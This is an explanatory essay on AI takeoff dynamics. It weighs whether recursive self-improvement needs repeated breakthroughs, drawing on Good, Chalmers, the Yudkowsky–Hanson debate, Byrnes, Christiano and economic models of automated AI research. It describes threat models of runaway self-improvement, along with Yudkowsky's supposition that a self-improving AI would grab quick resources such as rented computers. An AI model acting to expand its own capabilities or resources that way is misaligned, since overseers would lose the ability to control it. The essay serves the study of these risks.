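# Does an AI takeoff need a series of breakthroughs? The self-improvement ratio and the record of jumps in machine learning

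## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most accounts of how one could happen rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, with or without human researchers involved. AI systems already do part of this work. They now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The "intelligence explosion" in its title means that years of advances arrive within months or less. "Foom" is an older word for a takeoff that takes days to months and is driven by AI systems improving AI systems. AI researchers were using the word for its sound as early as 2008, according to the German magazine Der Spiegel (2026).

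How far self-improvement can go depends on what each round of improvement does for the next one. On one view, it goes far only if breakthroughs keep arriving. In its strongest form the argument has three premises:

1. Within any one approach to building AI, improvements yield ever less. Each round of incremental improvement (many small gains made inside the approach) makes possible a smaller next round. The self-improvement ratio, which is the size of the improvement that one round makes possible in the next, divided by the round's own size, therefore falls below 1.
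2. Only a step insight lifts the ratio again. A step insight is a single new idea that brings a gain far larger than the usual improvement; the standard example is the Transformer, the neural-network design of 2017 behind today's language models.
3. A takeoff continues only while the ratio stays at 1 or above.

So a sustained takeoff needs a series of step insights, because by the first premise each new approach eventually yields diminishing returns too.

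People with opposite expectations hold versions of this argument. Someone who thinks that one good idea could push the ratio well above 1 will expect years of ordinary progress, then a sudden takeoff when a researcher or an AI system finds the idea. Someone who thinks such ideas are rare will conclude from the same premises that no takeoff lasts. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay from the days of GPT-4, describes AI progress as a series of S-curves, in which fast growth is followed by a plateau. Its author expected generative AI to level off well short of superhuman ability. Rapid progress would resume only once developers found ways to add capacities such as memory and iterative exploration, and then only "for a while". *Lossy self-improvement*, a more recent essay from the language-model newsletter Interconnects, grants that AI will make the industry far better at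 "hill climbing", the search for small gains, but doubts that this will bring the paradigm shifts that new kinds of AI would require.

Others reject the requirement altogether. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) find it plausible that AI progress could accelerate through better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips fixed. They say explicitly that their analysis needs no discontinuous jumps, only ordinary improvements that feed back into the systems making them. If they are right, one of the first two premises is false.

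### Good's argument and the ratio

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), an article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and he thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

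That reasoning leaves out how large each improvement is compared with the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption in *The Singularity* (2010). His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how the thesis could fail. Beyond some point, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields only 2.5% in the one after that. If that pattern continued forever, no machine would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. There would be no explosion, even though every machine would design a better one, as Good said it would.

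In Chalmers's series the self-improvement ratio is 0.5. If the ratio is 0.8 instead and the first gain is 1 unit, the gains run 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. Their total is about 4.5 after ten rounds and never passes 5. With a ratio of 1.1, the gains run 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, and the total grows without limit, reaching about 16 after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty. A modest difference in the ratio can therefore determine whether the total levels off or keeps growing.

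The same sum shows what a step insight is supposed to do. Suppose the ratio is 0.8, the gains have dwindled to almost nothing, and then a new idea restores the gain per round to 1. The gains from that round onward add up to another 5 units before they dwindle again. Ten such ideas would bring 50 units. In this picture, progress can continue for a long time, but its long-run pace depends on how often new ideas arrive, however quickly the AI systems make the small improvements in between.

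All of this assumes that the ratio stays constant, which it may not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of these feedback loops, includes the case in which the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last, so the ratio is always below 1, yet the total grows without limit. It takes 83 rounds to get past 5, so this growth would hardly count as a takeoff. But it does mean that the third premise, read strictly, conflates gains that shrink with gains whose total has a ceiling. A ceiling is certain only if the ratio stays below some fixed number less than 1.

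A ceiling can also be high, depending on the size of a unit. A total of 5 units is trivial if each is a one per cent improvement, but 5 doublings make a system 32 times better than it was at the start, and 5 tenfold improvements make it 100,000 times better.

### Why the unit matters

The choice of unit also changes the ratio. If a system's score goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the gains in points are 1, 2 and 4, so the ratio is 2. The same gains measured in doublings are 1, 1 and 1, so the ratio is 1. A ratio of 1 therefore already means exponential growth if gains are measured in doublings and all rounds take equal time.

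Whether the process appears to be fading can depend on whether gains are counted in doublings or in points. Suppose the gains in doublings are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. The process is fading, and the score will level off at 32 times its starting value. But the gains in points grow for the first six rounds, from 1 to about 2.6, before they shrink. An observer who counted points would see a ratio above 1 during those rounds and might conclude that a takeoff was under way.

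Chalmers warns that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. His remedy is to insist on measures that fit the intuitive sense of "far more intelligent than a human". This only partly helps, because even natural measures can differ in this way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength as expressed in the odds of winning, and on that scale the same programs have improved exponentially.

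A second assumption, that all rounds take equal time, can also fail. A loop's generation time is how long one full round takes, and if it shrinks, the loop speeds up even when the gain per round stays the same. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, built a toy model of this in 1985. In it, AI systems that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Computer speed in the model becomes infinite after four years, even though the ratio, measured in doublings, is exactly 1 throughout.

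Nobody expects the real world to follow Solomonoff's model to the end, since physical limits would stop it first. Still, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a proof that when improvement comes in separate rounds, only a generation time that shrinks towards zero, and shrinks fast enough, can produce that kind of runaway. Larger and larger gains per round cannot do it alone, though they can produce growth faster than any exponential. A ratio is therefore informative only together with its unit and its generation time. (Economic models of the question mostly avoid the ratio and use r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.)

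### Three things that people call a step

Disputes about whether AI advances in steps are needlessly hard to settle because "step" has at least three meanings. A step in ideas is a new method or principle. A step in measured capability is a sudden rise in what systems score or can do, and it counts as a discontinuity if it equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. A step can also be the move from one model generation to the next, such as from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to GPT-3. The second premise concerns steps in ideas, but much of the evidence that people bring to it concerns the other two kinds.

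GPT-2 and GPT-3 show that the size of a new idea can differ greatly from the size of the capability gain that comes with it. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a coherent dialogue, translate between languages and write working computer code. This large gain took more computing power and hardly any new idea. The large idea, training a network to predict internet text word by word, was already in GPT-2, where its effect was unimpressive. Most of its value emerged gradually as developers made the models bigger.

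A new generation of models doesn't have to bring a step in capability. According to Eth and Davidson, the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave users about the same performance, faster and with less compute.

Small changes can also have large effects. Eth and Davidson's example is the discovery that adding "think step by step" to a prompt improves a language model's reasoning. Even without a discovery, a small improvement can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. If a job consists of 100 actions in a row and fails when any one of them goes wrong, a system that gets each action right 99% of the time finishes the job on about 37% of attempts. At 99.5%, it finishes on about 61%. That improvement of half a percentage point makes the system useful to an employer who needs better than even odds.

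The step between generations is especially doubtful evidence of breakthroughs, because it would appear with or without them. Every feedback loop that takes time moves in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume rises in separate steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second, which is too short for anyone to notice. In AI development a round can last months, so the steps are easy to see. A chart of model releases will look like stairs even if hundreds of tiny improvements went into each one.

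### Algorithmic progress and the compute-equivalent gain

Algorithmic progress means getting the same AI performance from less computation through better methods. To find out whether this progress came from large ideas or small ones, researchers usually compare ideas by how much computation they save. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to match an old method's performance. If the old method needs 100 units of computation to reach a given score and the new one needs 20, the gain is 5×.

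A developer can use that saving to run less computation or to build a more capable system. If the gain holds at the larger size, 100 units of computation with the new method do what 500 would have done with the old one. For some innovations the gain changes with scale, usually upward. Eth and Davidson observe that developers are generally much more excited by a more capable system than by a cheaper one, so savings in computation tend to turn into gains in ability.

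These gains multiply, so ten successive improvements of just under 18% each have the same effect on the computation needed as one idea worth 5×. A before-and-after comparison would look the same in both cases, so a breakdown by innovation is needed to show which one happened. The difference matters a great deal for the claim because, according to its first premise, small improvements like these run out.

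A compute-equivalent gain cannot be calculated if the old method could not reach the new performance with any amount of computation. Eth and Davidson concede that improvements in capability are much harder to quantify than improvements in efficiency, and they suspect that capability improvements have mattered more. Their model counts a new capability as a "doubling" of software when it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubled efficiency would, but this definition does not provide a way to measure the increase. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the related worry that, even with unlimited computation, current methods might not succeed in fields that lack a clean automatic way to rate the quality of an answer. If step insights matter most because they open up such tasks, a record of compute-equivalent gains will understate their importance, and even a perfectly smooth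 trend in efficiency would be weaker evidence against the claim than it looks.

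## The case that takeoff comes from large insights

The best-known case for a sudden takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk organisation. In 2008 he argued for it against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts, later published as a book. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole world economy, with no project far ahead of the others. They disagreed largely about whether improvements come in big lumps. Yudkowsky never quite claims that takeoff needs a series of large insights, though his side of the debate is the natural place to look for that claim.

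### Cascades, insights and recursion

During the debate Yudkowsky gave five reasons to expect a self-improving AI to advance in jumps. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains three of them.

A cascade happens when one improvement leads to another, often of a different kind. His example is farming. Farmers stayed in one place, so they traded with the same people repeatedly and ran up debts, and records of those debts were the beginnings of writing. Farming also produced surpluses that supported cities, where a few people could spend their whole lives thinking about one subject. From a distance, a run of these improvements looks like a jump, even if nobody searched for them any harder than before. A cycle is a more regular cascade, in which the same step repeats and each output becomes the next input.

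An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve many kinds of problems, as Newton's calculus did. This differs slightly from a step insight, which depends on the size of the gain. An idea that applies to many problems can bring little at first, as next-word prediction did in GPT-2. But an insight that makes many later improvements easier would raise the self-improvement ratio, and the second premise of the argument for a series of breakthroughs relies on that effect.

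The fourth reason is recursion, which means that a system's improvements make it better at finding further improvements. Most improvements have little or no effect of this kind. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that runs faster. Suppose it optimises itself and becomes 20% faster. It can now do 20% more optimising in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total speedup approaches a limit of 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the self-improvement ratio is 0.2.

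EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer. It worked with rules of thumb, and it could rewrite those rules and the rules for rewriting them. It designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without ever having played a human. Then it stopped finding improvements, even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight. EURISKO had plenty of recursion, since it could change almost anything about itself, but it had no abstract understanding to guide it towards useful changes.

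The fifth reason, which he called "magic", covers capabilities that people today cannot foresee, as the Victorians did not foresee nanotechnology. It adds little, because no evidence could count against it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a longer and more careful version of his case, Yudkowsky (2013) admits that an argument nobody can defeat is insensitive to reality. He means the rest of the case to hold without this reason.

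### The first nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. It corresponds to the self-improvement ratio.

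Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team added the 57th layer with neutron-absorbing rods inserted to hold the reaction down, and on 2 December they pulled the last rod out a little at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then steadied, because k was still below 1. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

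At a k of 0.9994 the level would have flattened out again, so a difference of about 0.1 per cent decided the outcome. This took no breakthrough, since the 57th layer was much like the 56th and the final step was to withdraw another foot of rod. Yudkowsky argues that an AI design might likewise take off just because someone runs it on vastly more computing power, as a pile goes critical when someone adds more identical bricks.

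His 2013 account also notes that about 0.6% of the neutrons in a pile come late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, Fermi's k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction could not have sustained itself. With them, the reaction grew, but only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second rather than every two minutes. A doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in both cases, so the 1,200-fold difference in speed comes entirely from the length of a round.

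For an AI system, building chip factories corresponds to the late neutrons, while rewriting its own code or renting existing computers corresponds to the prompt ones. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI would strongly prefer the quick investments, even if each brought only a small gain. He considers an improvement of 0.1% every hour far better than a hundredfold improvement once a year. The hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the year. On that reckoning, one step insight a year would matter less than many tiny improvements, provided that the AI kept finding them.

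The pile isn't evidence about whether it would, because Fermi's team could keep adding the same kind of brick, while an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to find a new improvement each time, and the remaining ones may be worse. Yudkowsky makes this point himself and says he is not arguing by analogy.

Fermi also had a theory from which he could work out the threshold, and nobody has one for AI. In the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a reader called Tyrrell used this point against Yudkowsky, arguing that Hanson was closer to Fermi's position because he was the one claiming to reason from an established model. Another reader replied that Fermi could test his model's precise predictions, whereas Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events.

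### Does Yudkowsky require a series of insights?

None of these texts claims that takeoff needs one large insight after another. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* treats insight as one of several sources of jumps, and Yudkowsky doubts that insight could drive a regular process. Insights often lead to further insights, but they "don't quite cycle". For example, nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

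In 2013 Yudkowsky described three ways a takeoff might start. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough that lets an AI understand and redesign more of its own algorithms. A population of self-modifying programs might go through some small cascades of improvement and then begin one that doesn't level off. Or someone with a lot of money might run existing algorithms on far more computing power than anyone had before. Only the first route needs a breakthrough, and one would be enough. He lists whether early growth would be smooth or jerky among the unanswered questions that matter for policy.

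On Yudkowsky's theory, if EURISKO stalled for lack of insight, then a system that keeps improving must be able to find its own insights. He expected a turning point when AI systems became able to do AI theory. But such a system would not have to wait for rare ideas from outside, and its own ideas would not all have to be large. An AI that understands why a small change worked has a better chance of finding another that works.

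Yudkowsky comes closest to discussing the first premise, that improvements within an approach yield less and less, when he answers the objection that humanity's past gains were one-offs. He replies that every gain is a one-off, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that there is no reason to expect gains to stop at any particular point. That is a fair answer to the objection, but the first premise only requires the gains to shrink, which they could do without ever stopping. He turns to evolution to argue that they need not shrink.

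### The argument from human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees have brains with broadly the same anatomy. The human brain is about four times as large, and Yudkowsky thinks that most of the remaining difference lies in better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the species, yet humans have been to the Moon. A modest biological change seems to have made humans enormously more capable.

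If better brains had become much harder to design as they improved, the later stages should have taken much longer. By Yudkowsky's dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He concedes that this argument is badly oversimplified, because nobody knows how much cognition improved in each interval. He therefore adds two arguments that don't depend on the dates.

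One argument concerns the brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy, the species can evolve a smaller brain and save the energy, or keep spending it and think more. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk. They grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

The other concerns the arithmetic of natural selection. A mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. By the same formulas, a mutation with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and needs about 77,000 generations. If improvements to early human brains had become that small, evolution would have nearly stalled.

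Yudkowsky concludes that evolution, a blind process, improved minds for millions of years without meeting sharply diminishing returns. An AI could apply its growing intelligence to improving minds, so each improvement would also speed up the search for the next. He expects this to lead to foom, a rapid, runaway increase in the AI's intelligence.

If he is right, the evidence counts against the first premise more than it supports the second. Evolution worked by small steps, and *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* attributes the large human advantage in ability to "a whole bag of design improvements" that led to one another, none of which was decisive alone.

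A common reply is that evolution was not selecting for technology. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so the poor engineering skills of chimpanzees are weak evidence of how hard such skills are to improve. Changes that would have made an ape a much better inventor may have been available for millions of years but almost useless to an ape without language or tools. Once early humans had some of both, those changes became useful and spread quickly. AI developers, by contrast, test for useful abilities all the time and profit from every gain, so they are less likely to leave a large, easy gain untouched for long. On this view, the evolutionary record shows how fast an ability can rise when selection for it starts late, so it is a poor guide to AI, where developers have selected for useful abilities from the beginning.

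Yudkowsky grants some of this. He thinks selection on brains probably did intensify, and he observes that people do science with brains that evolved mainly to understand and outwit other people, which he takes as a sign of how much room for improvement remains. He also discusses at length the related objection that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge build up across many people and generations, and that a species can acquire language only once. He answers that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for language, and that AI systems able to copy whole skills to one another would be much further past it. But he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims of this kind.

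If he were wrong and better brains brought strongly diminishing returns, he would expect several species with nearly human abilities, because the slower ones would have had time to catch up. He points out that there are millions of poisonous species and none is far ahead of the rest. The absence of other species with nearly human abilities is weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because if language and culture gave the first species to acquire them a runaway lead, that species would dominate even if brains themselves had become harder to improve.

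A growth curve that fits the historical record but produces no takeoff once AI systems do the research could also count against his view. He thinks history rules out most such curves, though he says the formal modelling still has to be done. He also predicts that any self-improving system will either stall without outside help or take off, with only a narrow band in between, so a long period of steady, substantial self-improvement would be evidence against him. The AI systems that now write most of their developers' code are not a clean test of this, because human researchers still help improve them.

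### Hanson's reply

Hanson replies that innovation consists mostly of many small gains, that large gains are rare, and that nobody has shown AI research to depend on them more than other fields do. If he is right, a project that makes an advance gains only a small lead, and its rivals can catch up before it makes the next. As Yudkowsky summarizes Hanson's position, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. Hanson has not confirmed this summary.

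Hanson argues from the history of growth, without a theory of how minds improve. He counts perhaps four occasions when a faster mode of growth began: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Between these transitions he sees steady growth. He predicted from this pattern that the next transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double in a week to a month, compared with roughly 15 years today. He expected this growth to come from a whole economy, and in particular from software copies of human minds, which owners could multiply as fast as they could buy computers.

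This bears on whether takeoff needs a series of insights. World output has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, and if Hanson is right about innovation, it has grown mostly through small gains. In terms of the pile, that would mean k has stayed slightly above 1 without a regular supply of giant ideas. The rare lumps he accepts changed the rate of growth, but growth continued between them. The economy is only a loose guide, though. It also kept adding workers and capital, so its growth can't show whether small software improvements would sustain themselves on a fixed stock of chips.

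Hanson also doubted that recursion was new. He pointed out that many past innovations had opened up possibilities for further innovation, yet increases in the growth rate were very rare. He was surprised by Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers might have made office workers only 10% more productive, even at building better computer tools. If the true figure is much higher, people have lived with a strong feedback loop for decades without an explosion. Yudkowsky replied that he was excluding most of the productivity gain and counting only the part that people could reinvest in making still better tools.

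Yudkowsky's main objection to Hanson is that human brains stayed essentially the same throughout past economic growth. People used inventions to make further inventions, but nobody could use them to enlarge a brain or rewrite its algorithms. He appeals to the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another. If chips improve at a steady rate while researchers think at a constant speed, researchers who think faster should make chips improve faster.

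Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning because it relies on quantities nobody can observe, such as the underlying difficulty of a problem. He wants new abstractions to be tested on familiar matters before anyone applies them to the distant future. Yudkowsky replies that historical comparisons don't lead to a single answer either, because everyone picks a different one. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online commentator compared it with failed prophecies of a new world.

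The dispute about lumps has the same problem. A record of mostly small innovations makes a giant one unlikely but can't rule it out. AI research might be an exception, but that possibility isn't evidence that it is one. Later events didn't settle the dispute either. The two men disagreed even about whether AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016, supported Yudkowsky's view.

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about who would be ahead, rather than whether progress would continue. A large insight that one project keeps to itself can give it a decisive lead. Small improvements are less likely to do that, especially if AI systems are similar enough for their developers to trade improvements. Hanson's arguments, and the fact that chess programs improved faster once programmers began to share code, persuaded Yudkowsky that a takeoff spread over many projects was "not completely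 unthinkable". Hanson's forecast would be wrong if one project outgrew the rest of the economy mainly through its own discoveries.

### Byrnes and the next paradigm

Byrnes (2025) writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that most AI safety researchers now consider Yudkowsky's scenario very unlikely or already refuted. They expect large language models to improve more or less continuously until they far surpass humans. Byrnes, himself a safety researcher, expects that language models will never get there. He thinks someone will discover a different kind of AI, and that this one idea will be enough for a very fast takeoff.

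His reason is that one human brain design, without modification, has produced farming, science, computers and rockets, and the instructions for building it fit in a rather small genome. He thinks these abilities come mostly from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as a single general-purpose learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. If so, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still to be found, and language models make up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

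On this basis, Byrnes guesses that an AI of the new kind could learn to think at human level and human speed on about one consumer gaming chip, training included. That would be a thousandth of the computation developers were using to train language models in 2022. He also estimates that between 0 and 30 person-years of further research might take the new approach from its first impressive results to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, AI systems and people put in millions of person-years to cross the same gap.

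A takeoff of this kind would be sharp even without recursive self-improvement. The system would become vastly more capable by learning, as a person does, without needing repeated redesign, so the self-improvement ratio matters little. Byrnes therefore gives insight a larger role than Yudkowsky does, but his argument requires only one insight rather than a series.

He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare in fields where a lot of money is at stake. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize but might still have a short proof. These cases show only that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. He relies on the brain as evidence that there is such an idea in AI.

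Readers disputed that part in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. One pointed out that several newer neural-network designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the Transformer without substantially exceeding it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the whole approach might have a limit that all these designs share, which is roughly what Byrnes believes. A third doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple enough for anyone to discover nearly all at once. The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is vulnerable to this objection. A fourth hoped that early versions of the new AI would learn badly before they learn well, which would give its developers and everyone else some warning.

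Another objection is that language models will find the new paradigm themselves, which would make the breakthrough a product of gradual progress. Byrnes expects the models to be little more than helpful research tools. He says the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous even if he is wrong about that.

His view is wrong if language models, with whatever additions developers make to them, reach superintelligence. He wrote in 2025 that the answer would probably come "quite soon". If language models stall, that would confirm only half of his view because, as one of his readers objected, it would not mean that the world is one simple insight away from something much better.

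## The case that many small improvements suffice

Byrnes's new kind of AI would go from its first impressive results to superintelligence with little in between. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks powerful technologies rarely arrive like that. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to design, because it can be worse in whichever way is most convenient, such as costing more or breaking down more often. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, so one of them will probably get the worse version working first.

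On this view progress is continuous, but it can still be fast. Christiano expects a "slow takeoff", meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling is growth of about 19% a year, far beyond anything the world economy has sustained. He also thinks a slow takeoff would change the world earlier than a sudden one, because weaker systems would have large effects while developers were still working towards the strongest.

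Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI system is very good at improving AI, there will be systems that are mediocre at it, and they will already have sped up research. The arithmetic supports his argument. If the self-improvement ratio stays constant below 1, the total gain from all the rounds is the first gain divided by (1 − ratio). A ratio of 0.5 therefore doubles human researchers' contribution, 0.9 multiplies it by 10, and 0.99 multiplies it by 100. If the ratio rises gradually towards 1, the effects become large before it reaches 1, as they did in Fermi's pile.

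Even if progress is continuous, the worse system could precede the better one by years or by days. Christiano expects years, which seems reasonable for a crowded field in which developers take every gain they can find. But if Byrnes is right that at most 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, a company with 1,000 researchers could in theory do that research in eleven days. Slightly worse versions would still come first, but hardly anyone would have time to notice them. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the best historical counterexample to his argument, and he attributes that jump to special features of the physics, such as the huge gap between the energy released by chemical and nuclear reactions.

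Progress might also jump when AI systems take over the last research task that only people could do, because people who still do 1% of the research may hold up the other 99%. Christiano thinks that by then people will be improving the output only modestly. Developers have good reason to shift work away from a slow and expensive step well before machines match people at it.

### A model of AI systems doing the research

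Christiano's argument leaves open whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI systems do all the research. Most attempts to answer that question start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why technology advances at a steady pace even though the number of researchers keeps growing. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research drives growth inside it, while the supply of researchers comes from outside.

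Let A be the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling A doubles the useful work that the same chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. The speed at which A rises is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of research, and the exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, since some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

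The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives its percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). Each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve by about 29% if β is 0.5, and by about 43% if β is 0.8.

As long as people do the research, L rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, C, the amount of labour depends on the software itself, so that L = C · A. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more productive ones. Putting C · A in place of L gives

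dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent of A now includes λ, because better software supplies more labour, and −β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If the exponent is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling is quicker than the last if the exponent is above 1, and slower if it is below 1. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

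*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas r here means λ/β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they generally differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, for example, Ord's r is 1.1 and the r here is 1.2.

In that example, doubling A doubles the labour, which speeds up growth by 52%, while the harder ideas slow it by 29%. Growth is about 7% faster overall, so the next doubling takes 93% as long. Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times better, take about 7.5 times as long as the first. If β is 0.8, r is 0.75 and the harder ideas outweigh the extra labour. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last, and ten take about 20 times as long as the first.

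If the first doubling takes a month, the thousandfold improvement arrives after seven and a half months when r is 1.2 and after twenty months when r is 0.75. Both are fast by ordinary standards, and the difference becomes dramatic only later. The next ten doublings take less than four months when r is 1.2 and almost seven years when it is 0.75. Eth and Davidson give a similar example with r at 0.7, where software improves about 30-fold in just under a year before it slows further. They compare this very roughly with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from all causes, including more and better chips.

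### What a breakthrough would change

This model has no term for a breakthrough. In it, A rises smoothly, and small improvements alone can keep it accelerating. A breakthrough would appear as a sudden jump in A, say by a factor of four. When r is 1.2, the jump saves the time of two doublings, and growth then continues as it would have from that level anyway. When r is 0.75, the jump only makes doublings become slow sooner.

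The jump does not alter r in either case. An insight would have the effect that the second premise describes only if it lowered β, making later ideas easier to find, or raised λ. The model treats both as constants, although past breakthroughs may have influenced the values that researchers infer from history.

The model also shows a gap in the first premise. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, since β is positive, but the next round of improvement isn't necessarily smaller, because the research workforce grows too. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, and after it the same chips can run two such researchers. If the second doubling takes 3 papers and the third 4.5, each is 50% harder than the one before. But the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, because the number of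 researchers doubles each time.

If the number of papers instead triples at each stage, to 6 and then 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. The doublings get faster only if the number of papers grows by less than a factor of two at each stage. In the model, r is about 1.7 in the first version and about 0.63 in the second.

If gains are measured in doublings over equal periods, the self-improvement ratio is above 1 when r is above 1 and below 1 when r is below 1. Even when r is below 1, A has no ceiling in this model. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, A eventually grows as the fifth power of time. The monthly gain in doublings keeps shrinking, but the total grows without limit, as does the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A ceiling would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as the physical limits of a fixed stock of chips.

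### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before automation happens if they assume that λ and β will stay the same when AI systems take over. If software and research labour have both grown at steady percentage rates, the extra labour must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of the ideas, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. Eth and Davidson estimate r this way for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm in one survey improved by 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while employment and degrees in American computing grew by about 7% a year. That makes r about 4, though they place little trust in the figure.

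They rely more on Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and related work. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and it looks at software because software research is arguably the closest proxy for the research that goes into AI systems. The estimates that Eth and Davidson take from it vary widely:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
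| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little training data a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Computer vision (how little computation training takes) | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the five to leading AI systems. Its estimate ranges widely, from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, and uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for the amount of research. They add that early, unpublished work at Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

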